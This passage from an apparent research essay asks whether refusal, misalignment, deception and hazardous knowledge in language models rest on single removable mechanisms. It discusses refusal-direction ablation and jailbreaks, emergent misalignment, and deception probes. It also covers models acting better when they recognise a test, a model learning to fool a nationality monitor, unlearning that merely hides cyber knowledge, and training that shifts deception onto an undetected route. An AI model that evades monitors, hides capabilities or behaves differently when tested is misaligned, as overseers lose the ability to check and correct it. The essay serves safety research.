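The 11-category study also computed a single direction from all the categories together, and reports that deleting it suppressed refusal broadly. Simple geometry suggests why it might. Suppose the direction for category i is

rᵢ = s + uᵢ,

where s is a component shared by all the categories and uᵢ is specific to one. Let every s and u have length 1 and be perpendicular to the rest. Any two categories then have a cosine similarity of 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, in the middle of the typical range.

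A request in category 2 adds s + u₂ to the activation. Deleting category 1's direction subtracts half of r₁ and leaves

½s + u₂ − ½u₁,

which still contains half of the shared component. Now take the average of all 11 directions, m = s + (u₁ + … + u₁₁)/11. Deleting m subtracts exactly m and leaves

u₂ − (u₁ + … + u₁₁)/11,

which contains none of s. The same is true for every category, because averaging keeps what the directions have in common and dilutes what is specific to each. If later layers need s in order to refuse, deleting m stops refusals in all 11 categories, even though most of each category's specific part is still there.

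The measurements only partly fit this picture. According to the study's summary, deleting the mixed direction stopped 87 percent of refusals in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama 3 and 81 percent in Gemma. But in the detailed results, the Qwen figure is for a direction computed from safety requests alone, and the other two come from the best runs of a more selective mix. Deleting a direction computed from equal numbers of examples from each category stopped an average of only 35, 38 and 46 percent, compared with 87, 61 and 76 percent for the safety-only direction. The quality of the examples therefore seems to matter at least as much as their variety.

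A similarity of about 0.5 is also poor evidence of a shared component, because the method alone can produce it. The researchers computed 10 of the 11 directions by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts from each category's average. Even if the averages for two categories and for the harmless prompts were mutually perpendicular and equal in length, the two differences would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Better evidence of a shared component is that deleting one direction can stop refusals in many categories.

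### Wrong answers under harmful framing

A refusal mechanism can also affect answers that contain no refusal. In a preliminary study from November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly. When a statement before each question suggested that the user meant to use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent.

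Under the harmful framing, a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93 percent of cases. Certain attention heads normally use such features to carry the right option forward, but features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature and reduced these heads' attention to the right option. The researchers called the refusal feature "refuse and redirect" because in other texts it is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Steering this one feature down brought accuracy back to 93 percent.

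The model's accuracy of 48.1 percent matches guessing, whereas a model that reliably withheld the right answer would have scored close to zero. The result fits the researchers' account of muddled attention better than it fits deliberate deception.

The harm detectors were harder to control. Turning down the harm-detection feature on the right option did not consistently restore the right answer. The researchers suggest the model may assess harm in many places across its layers before the result reaches the refusal feature. They also found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice. The same feature may therefore contribute to several kinds of withholding, though the researchers had not yet tested this by steering.

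### Three readings

These results might show one mechanism that refuses in several styles, several mechanisms with a shared component, or one output stage with many causes.

Under the one-mechanism interpretation, the reason for a refusal affects only its wording. The steering results fit this well, but steering can cause a behavior without using all the mechanisms that normally produce it. If there were only one mechanism, deleting an accurate estimate of its direction should also have stopped most refusals of incomplete and unsupported requests.

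On the second reading, those leftover refusals come from parts that the safety direction does not cover. This reading also fits the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, though these may be several parts of one mechanism.

The output-stage reading works best for harmful requests. It explains why a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, why harm has more varied representations than refusal, and why turning down one feature in Claude worked when turning down a harm detector did not. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) adds the model's persona to the causes of refusal. But if every refusal passed through a single output stage, the deletion would not have left so many non-safety refusals. The most plausible account is that most refusals of harmful requests pass through a common late stage, while some other refusals partly bypass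 it.

Refusal supports the reductionists' general claim only if a single mechanism produces it, at least for harmful requests in a given model. The pessimists need it to come from several mechanisms that share no component an engineer could remove without crippling the model. The evidence here is against the pessimists, since a single deletion stopped most refusals of harmful requests in model after model and did little other damage. They can cite Llama 2 with its safety instructions, or the 20 percent of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 still refused, as possible signs of a second mechanism.

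The view that control needs only reliable interventions is compatible with any of the three readings, provided the intervention reaches the shared component or the output stage. But on the output-stage reading, the intervention gives less control than it seems to, because it changes whether the model refuses and may not change its assessment of harm.

### A single point of failure

Developers usually want to preserve refusal, so a component that makes it easy to remove is a weakness. Arditi and colleagues said that the mechanism's simplicity raised concerns about current safety training. Anyone who can edit the weights can exploit this weakness, and so can some people who only write prompts. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them reduced activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83 percent. *The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar, 2026) describes a "safety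 axis" that is both a critical vulnerability and a precise tool for defense.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues strengthened the features behind refusal while a model ran. The model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on a range of ordinary tasks, even when the input was safe.

Coalson and Hong instead tried to give refusal more realizers. They found a direction that refusal depended on, suppressed it, and trained the model to refuse without it. They then found the direction refusal now depended on, suppressed both, and trained the model again. The finished models had several independent refusal directions, and the jailbreaks could not suppress them all at once. Across five models, the training lowered the jailbreaks' success rate by 90 to 97 percent, to an average of 1.6 percent. The models still answered 88.5 percent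 of harmless prompts.

These tests covered attacks through prompts. Someone with the weights could repeat the search for directions but would need to find every one, as in the earlier calculation about five realizers. The extra directions would just as much hinder a developer who wanted to change how the model refuses.

The experiment also suggests that the bottleneck in today's models comes from how developers train them, since ordinary safety training doesn't push a model to develop a second way of refusing. The process used in the experiment could also create backups for an unwanted disposition. If developers suppressed a direction for deception during training, but the training still rewarded deceptive answers, the model might learn to deceive without that direction.

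## Whether broader dispositions answer to a single direction

Refusal is unusually easy to study because it often appears in a model's first few words and is easy for a grader to recognize. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, risk-taking and a misaligned persona can each take many forms, and two people may disagree about whether a given answer shows one of them. Finding a single direction that reliably controlled one of these broader dispositions would be stronger evidence for mechanism-level control than the refusal results are.

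### From insecure code to robbing banks

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, training it further on a comparatively small dataset of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

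Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while behaving worse in open-ended conversation.

Because the training data are narrow and the effect is broad, training may be strengthening something general that the model already contained. Anna Soligo and colleagues found evidence for this in 2025. They computed misalignment directions from the answers of models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, subtracting averages as researchers do for refusal. Li, Dai and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that these directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misalignment in one model with a direction taken from another, as we would expect if the models shared a realizer.

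### A toxic persona

Wang and colleagues looked for the shared element with a sparse autoencoder that separated GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. Steering toward these features made the original model misaligned, and steering away from them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

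The most effective feature was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the models did not fail the misalignment tests until that share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

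Wang and colleagues suggest that during pretraining a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them unpleasant. An unpleasant character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character is one way for the model to fit the fine-tuning data. The model then takes on the character's other habits too.

But the term "misaligned persona" may cover several characters, because the ten features did not all have the same effect and different datasets activated different features. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement.

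Steering away from a feature is a weaker test of whether misalignment depends on it than deleting the feature. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the feature's direction can push its activation below zero, and this may suppress misalignment that the feature was not causing.

### Three shared attention heads

Models with similar directions might still use different parts to compute them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) checked this in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned respectively on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head moved the activations toward that copy's misalignment direction.

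Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If the rankings had been unrelated, the chance of even one such head would have been about 1 in 1,000. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model and compared this with replacing random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
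|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable across copies. Transplanting their outputs from one copy into another restored 59 to 119 percent of the effect that the second copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

This is good evidence of a shared component, but it comes from only nine prompts and one small model. The copies also inherited nearly everything from the same base model, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained separately. And since 11 to 23 percent of answers were still misaligned, the five heads cannot be the whole mechanism.

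### Where the shared direction fails

The three datasets in that experiment all consist of advice. Li and colleagues suspected that this shared format made the directions look more universal than they are. In Olmo 3.1 32B, they found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. They also rewrote the medical advice as computer code with the same content. In a Qwen model, the direction from the rewritten data had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice.

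They then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28 percent, so copying the edit from one model to the other more than tripled the original rate.

The two models may be misaligned through different mechanisms, which would be multiple realization across training runs. Or they may share a mechanism that the difference in averages estimates badly. A model trained on code may write more code in its misaligned answers, and a direction computed from those answers would then partly represent programming. The OpenAI results favor the second explanation, since the toxic persona feature reduced misalignment in a group of models that included one trained on insecure code. But neither explanation accounts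 for the increase. Deleting an irrelevant direction should have left the rate about the same, so this one probably included something that was restraining the medical model.

Li and colleagues also dispute that the whole model switches to an evil persona. They found that a fine-tuned model behaves worse on prompts whose representations in the original model are closer to those of the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness". They found no consistent relationship when they instead prompted the original models to be evil. This counts against a simple on-off switch, but a persona could still be a shared component that activates more strongly when prompts are more similar to the fine-tuning data.

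Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer an explanation that does not need a persona. Features overlap, so training that strengthens one also strengthens harmful features with similar directions. Different datasets would then strengthen different harmful features. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which studies a related effect, found that each domain had its own misalignment directions, with "no single 'evilness' vector".

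Emergent misalignment may be less stable than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that superficial features of the training data, such as answer length, strongly affected how easily models became misaligned or recovered.

Even a direction that works may control only part of the disposition. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice and then steered it with an honesty vector from the original model. Depending on the steering method, the model's honesty score rose from 46.2 percent to 79.4 or 74.6 percent, above the 56.3 percent it scored before the fine-tuning. But its rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7 percent to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, so at least half of the misalignment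 remained.

### Persona vectors for evil and sycophancy

Researchers can also find directions of this kind in a model that is not misaligned. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which they computed by comparing a model's activations under contrasting system prompts, such as instructions to be evil and instructions to be kind. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors, so a developer can compute the vector before fine-tuning and watch for the shift.

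*Steering at the Source* (2026) uses a broad definition of each trait. Evil is actively seeking to harm, manipulate and cause suffering out of malice and hatred, and sycophancy is putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted the evil text produced by a persona vector into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, in response to injured pride, in the name of an ideal, and for pleasure. Injured pride and idealism were rare, as was emotional validation in the sycophantic text. The study also found that differences in a vector's geometry corresponded to different versions of the persona.

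A developer who subtracts the evil vector from one model and sees its cruelty disappear has learned little about another model that would harm people for a cause. Correcting the second might require a different vector, even though most people would call both models evil.

### Saying and doing

Many tests of emergent misalignment grade what a model says about itself, including what it would do if it ruled the world. A direction that changes these answers may not change how the model acts. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds for risk-taking in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

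They measured behavior with two tasks from psychology, one in which the model turns over cards and one in which it pumps up a balloon. In both, continuing can earn more but risks a loss. They measured self-report with two questionnaires. They added each steering direction to the same layers at the same relative strength for the tasks and the questionnaires, and counted an effect only if it was far outside the range that random directions produced.

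| Material used to build the direction | Changed behavior | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | 0 of 40 cases | 31 of 40 cases |
| The model's own choices in a task | 16 of 16 cases | Typical effect no larger than for random directions |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a task | 11 of 16 cases | 24 of 32 cases |

The directions built from instructions seem to control both, but this may partly be because the instructions included phrases such as "Flip as many cards as possible", which could simply make a model choose larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed such cues from the directions, only 32 percent of the effect on behavior remained, and they could no longer distinguish it from the effect of random directions at any strength they tried.

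Even "risky behavior" may be too broad a category for a single direction. A direction built from a model's choices in one task kept only 7 percent of its effect in a second task. It may have represented something closer to turning over more cards than to taking risks in general.

Kocielnik and colleagues also added a direction for behavior to one for self-report. Self-report and behavior both moved as intended in 91 percent of cases. When they reversed the self-report direction, the two moved opposite ways in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks. A developer could also steer a model with a description of a cautious person and see the expected change on a questionnaire, without realizing that the model's decisions had stayed the same.

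This is a different problem from multiple realizability, since filling in a questionnaire and turning over a card are different manifestations, and so belong to different dispositions that people call by one name. Within self-report, though, the results suggest that testing components one at a time can mislead. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed from the risk-attitude directions whatever they shared with one other family of self-report directions, an average of 72 percent of the effect survived, but only 7 percent survived when they removed what the directions shared with all the other families together.

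The experiments covered single decisions, so they leave open whether saying and doing are also separate in long tasks, where a model writes down its plans and then acts on them.

### One vector for four tasks

The effect of steering can also vary between prompts in ways that averages don't show. Daniel Tan and colleagues warned in 2024 that the effect depends on the input and can come from irrelevant features of the examples used to make the steering vector. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they added a few random fragments of text to the ends of questions. Across four misaligned models, the spread in "evilness" between versions of the same question averaged between 51.5 and 74.1 points on a 100-point scale. When they used a misalignment direction of the kind introduced by Soligo and colleagues to predict these changes, the correlation was 0.69 for one model and −0.06 for another.

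Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, goes further and questions whether directions are the right thing to look for. The linear representation hypothesis holds that directions stand for concepts. In a common version, moving further along a direction strengthens its concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt trained steering vectors that violate both rules.

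The first experiment produced a single vector and four strengths at which to apply it. Adding the vector to a model's activations steered the model toward a different task at each strength, such as writing with a negative tone. The second experiment produced two vectors that steered toward different tasks, and their sum steered toward a third task unrelated to the first two.

In Hewitt's first experiment, changing α in the formula x' = x + αr changed which behavior the model showed, rather than how strongly it showed one behavior. A developer who has tested a vector at strengths 2 and 4 therefore can't assume that strength 3 does something in between. Similarly, a vector against deception and a vector against sycophancy might each pass every test alone but do something unexpected together. This may not happen often, since Kocielnik and colleagues usually got the effect they expected from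 adding two directions, but the developer still has to test the combination.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. An optimizer produced them to have a strange property, so they may not correspond to anything the model represents. Hewitt sees no reason to consider the usual alternatives more natural. An average of activations is also an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and optimized vectors steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it and show that the definition excludes these cases, but allows that such a definition may exist.

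This is a good answer for an engineer, who should judge a vector by what it does, but it is less convincing as an argument about how models represent concepts. An optimizer can exploit dormant pathways, and one could call a vector natural only if the model's activations take similar values on ordinary text. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, likewise conclude that the evidence is much stronger for some features being linear than for all of them.

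In Hewitt's first experiment, one direction could produce many dispositions, which is the reverse of multiple realizability. Because both can occur, counting directions is a poor way to count mechanisms.

### Stick insects and poker players

Developers may want to control deception more than any other disposition, but it is unclear whether the word names one thing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adapt a classification from research on animals in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind study. A stick insect deceives passively, by its appearance, an opossum plays dead by reflex when threatened, and a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Smith and colleagues care most about the last kind, strategic deception, because a system capable of it could also work around its developers' tests.

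The same output can come from a reflex or a strategy. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers rewarded a model for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarize the other applicants' cases in more critical language. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may just have formed a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect simple kinds of deception to have their own mechanisms.

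A probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations. Its quality is often measured as the probability that it scores a deceptive answer higher than an honest one, so guessing gets 0.5. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive answers. A standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is a ceiling because they chose after seeing the results. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Deceptive answers were therefore easy to recognize within most of the datasets, but the activation patterns that distinguished them differed from one dataset to another.

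A direction that detects lies may also have little to do with deception. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, although other tests show that it does know. They computed a direction from personas that falsely claim ignorance, and it flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", true or false. When the lies and honest denials in Llama 3.3 70B had identical wording, none of their persona directions separated the two better than the range for random directions at the model's middle layer. A direction based on whether the model knew the answer separated them in two of four models, and narrowly in a third.

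*Rift* (2026) reports results that better support a common mechanism. A probe trained on one model family detected lies in two others, and the signal also transferred between languages and between role-play and a bluffing game. But in both formats the researchers asked the model to deceive, so the probe may have detected compliance with the request, which would be absent when a model deceives on its own initiative.

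*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that it is sometimes possible to detect deception inside a model without being able to control it, so even a universal probe may not provide a direction to ablate.

### When the model recognizes a test

A model may also treat a test as fiction. Smith and colleagues examined a prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When they asked it who would be most likely to write prompts from the same benchmark, it very often guessed an AI researcher. If the model was writing a story, it was not trying to make anyone believe the lie.

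Recognizing a test can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Its good conduct might then be a disposition triggered partly by being tested. Developers can investigate this by steering the model to suppress the representations that accompany such recognition. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and reported in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, that misaligned behavior increased in some cases. The increase suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was, though steering can also cause misbehavior as a side effect.

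### Shapiro's dilemma for deception

Shapiro's dilemma about corkscrews also applies to deception. Either a reflexive lie and a strategic one depend on the same internal properties, and so have one realizer, or they share almost nothing, and "deception" names several dispositions, as "jade" names two minerals. In both cases, deception is not a single disposition with several distinct realizers.

The probe studies favor the second option for lying in general, but strategic deception could still be one kind. Smith and colleagues noted in 2025 that models usually had to write out a complex deception before they could carry it out, which gave such cases a shared mechanism that anyone could read, but they did not expect this to last. They also described a possibility that would be worse for mechanism-level control, using the example of a chess program. The program may often attack by moving one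 piece out of another's way without having any internal feature for that tactic, because each instance comes out of a general search for good moves. If strategic deception arose in the same way, as in Soares's story, there would be no separate deception mechanism to remove.

A developer can divide deception into narrower dispositions and find a separate intervention for each. Natarajan and colleagues recommend something similar for probes, advising organizations to decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and match the probes to them. This approach gives up on finding a single intervention for honesty, and it leaves out any kind of deception the developer didn't anticipate.

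## Whether a removed capability or disposition stays removed

An intervention that stops one narrow kind of deception may stop working if the developers, or anyone else with the weights, train the model further. The behavior could return because the edit hid or missed an existing realizer, or because training built a new one. Both cases differ from compensation within a single run, which requires no further training.

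Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, in which researchers train or edit a model to remove a capability or body of knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. This is better evidence about knowledge than about dispositions. Unlike a fact, a tendency to deceive has no right answer that researchers can look for inside a model, and a model doesn't normally learn it from texts that state it.

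### Low scores without forgetting

Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model questions about what it was meant to forget. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, points out that methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that the answers reveal whatever knowledge is left. Methods that intervene only while the model runs have a more obvious weakness, since they may suppress an answer but leave the underlying representation intact.

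Shone and Dunlap tested whether unlearning had removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from publicly available models. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to a Chinese news report on their study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), they gave 23 models an exam of 1,987 multiple-choice questions and scored it in two ways.

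In the conventional test, the model picks A, B, C or D. Some of the models scored close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The other test leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The nine remaining models may have lost the knowledge, or their training may have hidden it well enough to escape both tests. The gap between the two scores matters most for models whose weights are public, because someone else could restore the hidden knowledge. A company that runs its own model without releasing the weights may be satisfied if the answer never reaches a user.

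### Disturbed computation and blocked outputs

A low exam score is multiply realizable. The model may have lost the knowledge, something may disrupt the computation that would retrieve it, or something may suppress the answer after the model has worked it out. In the last two cases the model still has the knowledge, and Shone and Dunlap found signs of both.

They compare disruptive unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. Here the input is text about cybersecurity, which makes the unlearned network disrupt its own computation. 凤凰网 reports that the methods that looked most successful on the conventional exam were of this kind. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 research note, had already found an example. RMU, then a recent unlearning method, worked mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts, and removing the junk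 mostly reversed the effect.

Other methods block the output. One is gradient ascent, which trains the model to have a higher error on the text it should forget. After unlearning with this and three similar methods, the right answer still seemed to form partway through the layers, but other answers overtook it near the end. Training had also amplified a group of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, making them 3 to 50 times more active, and several hundred times with one method.

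An auditor who reads the middle layers may see a blocked answer. A disturbed computation is harder to detect because the answer may never form while the disturbance lasts. Two other unlearning methods had shifted the model's activations in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. The models ranked the right answer first on 32 to 47 percent of questions, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance. When the researchers removed the shift, the figure rose to 72 to 84 percent. Even with the stricter exam, an auditor could therefore have concluded that these models had forgotten much of the subject.

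The concealment could also involve far fewer neurons than the knowledge. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, and in several models the researchers brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place by restoring only a few dozen neurons to their earlier state. In the companion study, by contrast, deleting a single fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When the researchers disrupted the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. A plausible wrong answer like this is somewhat better evidence that a fact is gone than a garbled answer, because the rest of the computation still works.

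*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) suggests why unlearning so often fails to remove what it targets. Training to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" only has to make "Paris" less likely. The model could do this by forgetting the fact, but also by forgetting what "capital" means or that "is" calls for an answer. The training weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 percent as much as it weakened the sentence about France. Most of the change therefore affected something the two sentences share, and the fact about France might have survived.

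### What retraining brings back

Researchers can also test for hidden knowledge without inspecting the model's internals, by training the model a little further. But this retraining might teach the knowledge afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by dividing the supposedly forgotten facts into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess the facts in one from those in the other. They retrained unlearned models on one group and tested them on the other.

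After retraining, the models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy. A model that had answered 75 percent of the questions correctly before unlearning would be back at 66 percent. If unlearning had erased both groups, the models should have kept failing the test. Because the retraining contained no information about the tested facts, the old realizers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

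Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning may be less robust for facts learned in pretraining than for facts recently taught by fine-tuning. Some researchers test unlearning only on recently taught facts, which may overstate how well a method works on pretraining knowledge. Many dispositions that developers care about form in later training, so there is some reason to hope that they are easier to remove, but there is less reason if later training mostly reuses existing neurons.

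*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes the unlearning methods of 2024 as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". This fairly describes what the methods achieve, but they seldom work through refusal itself. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a refusal direction in models that had unlearned hazardous biology through six different methods, and could extract a clean one from only one model.

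Forgotten information can be recovered without changing a model's weights. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study of models that seemed, by standard tests, to have forgotten certain information. The researchers recovered it by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that they succeeded in up to 84.3 percent of tests. That is the highest figure, so typical rates were lower, but a user who could only enter prompts could have recovered the same information.

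Removal may still be possible despite these failures. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, report that editing a concept's features directly in the weights removes it more precisely and reliably than earlier approaches. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* notes that ordinary training tends to disable unwanted capabilities without removing them, and finds that deleting individual weights by their importance works much better than deleting whole neurons. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* proposes training a model on documents full of false statements about the dangerous subject. If the falsehoods are convincing enough, the true information in the model can no longer be distinguished from the false, so someone who finds the old realizer cannot recognize it and gains little from it. The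 drawback is that the model also confidently misinforms people who have good reasons to ask about the subject.

### How training can build a new realizer

Even a complete removal may not last if later training rewards the behavior. Suppose two routes through a network contribute u and v to the score of a deceptive answer, and training rewards the model most when the total is 10. The developers have a detector that reads only u, and they penalize whatever it reads. Training then tries to lower the loss

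L = (u + v − 10)² + u².

The model starts with all its deception on the route that the detector reads.

| | u | v | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by the old route | 10 | 0 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| No deception | 0 | 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Half by each route | 5 | 5 | 0 + 25 = 25 |
| Deception by the new route | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

If the model stops deceiving, it loses as much reward as it avoids in penalties, so the loss is the same as at the start. Switching to the new route avoids the penalties without losing any reward. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so it shrinks u and enlarges v until the detector reads zero and the model deceives as much as before. Ablation can have the same result. If developers hold u at zero and train further, the loss is (v − 10)², and v again grows to 10.

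The penalty is harmful here only because the rest of the training still rewards deception. If the rest of the training rewarded a total of 0 instead, the lowest loss would be at u = v = 0, and no new realizer would form. The example also assumes that a second route exists and that the detector does not read it. A real network may have no such route that training can easily reach. But Bailey and colleagues conclude that networks can carry out one behavior with many different activation patterns, which suggests that such a route will often be available. A detector therefore provides weaker evidence of honesty when developers train against it than when they use it only for checking.

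Farr and colleagues questioned whether structural properties would stay fixed as AI systems advance. Continued training can change these properties even within one system. Coalson and Hong used such changes when they suppressed one refusal direction after another so that the model would learn to refuse without them.

When a removed fact returns, Deeb and Roger's method can show whether the old realizer survived. The method would work less well for deception. If training on a few deceptive examples made a model deceptive in general, the training might have uncovered an old disposition, but emergent misalignment can also appear in models that nobody has tried to correct.

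### Giving a capability one location

Searching a finished model for every realizer is hard, so some researchers decide before training where a capability will form. They do this by controlling which weights learn from which texts. In ordinary training, each text changes each weight w according to

w ← w − η m g,

where the gradient g measures how the model's error depends on that weight, η is a small step size, and m is always 1. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), m depends on the text and on where the weight is. For a text about virology, it might be 1 in a reserved region of the network and 0 everywhere else. If η is 0.1 and g is 2, a weight in the reserved region changes by 0.2 and a weight outside it does not change. The network still uses all its parts to process the text, but only the reserved region learns from it. After training, developers delete the region. Like the switchable modules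 of Roland and colleagues, the region is meant to be a component that every realizer shares.

*Gradient Routing* tested this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. After the deletion and some retraining, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on the virology texts and 0.032 higher on general text. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each next word fell by 17 percent on the virology texts (e^(−0.182) ≈ 0.83) and by 3 percent on general text.

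A 17 percent average fall could still reflect a large loss of virology knowledge, because most words in a virology text are ordinary English. If only a tenth of the words required knowledge of virology and the whole increase in loss fell on those, their loss would rise by 1.82, and the model would give them about a sixth of their former probability. The average cannot show whether this happened or whether the model became slightly worse at everything in the texts, so finding out what the model still knows would require testing it with questions about virology. The 3 percent is the general ability lost as a side effect.

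The method also needs labels to identify texts about the dangerous subject, and labels are never complete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces Anthropic's improved variant, selective gradient masking, and reports that unlabeled dangerous texts still changed mainly the reserved parameters. Once a group of parameters has begun to specialize in a subject, further text on that subject mostly trains the same group. If a classifier finds 95 percent of 10,000 dangerous documents, the other 500 will still mainly change the parameters that developers later set to zero.

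Both methods shape a model from the start, so they don't help someone who already has a trained one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge within a trained mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. The method sets aside some experts as targets for the hazardous knowledge. Hazardous text updates only the target experts, and general text updates only the original ones. On general text, the method also sets each target expert's score to −∞ so that the router cannot choose it. The router then uses the highest-scoring original experts, which learn to do general work without the target experts' help.

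The method relies on the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decaying once training no longer supports it. Because unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it, a low score afterward would not be enough to confirm this decay. A retraining test like Deeb and Roger's would be more convincing. The method also freezes the attention layers and the experts that process every token, so any hazardous knowledge they contain will remain after developers delete the target experts.

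### Capabilities that never form

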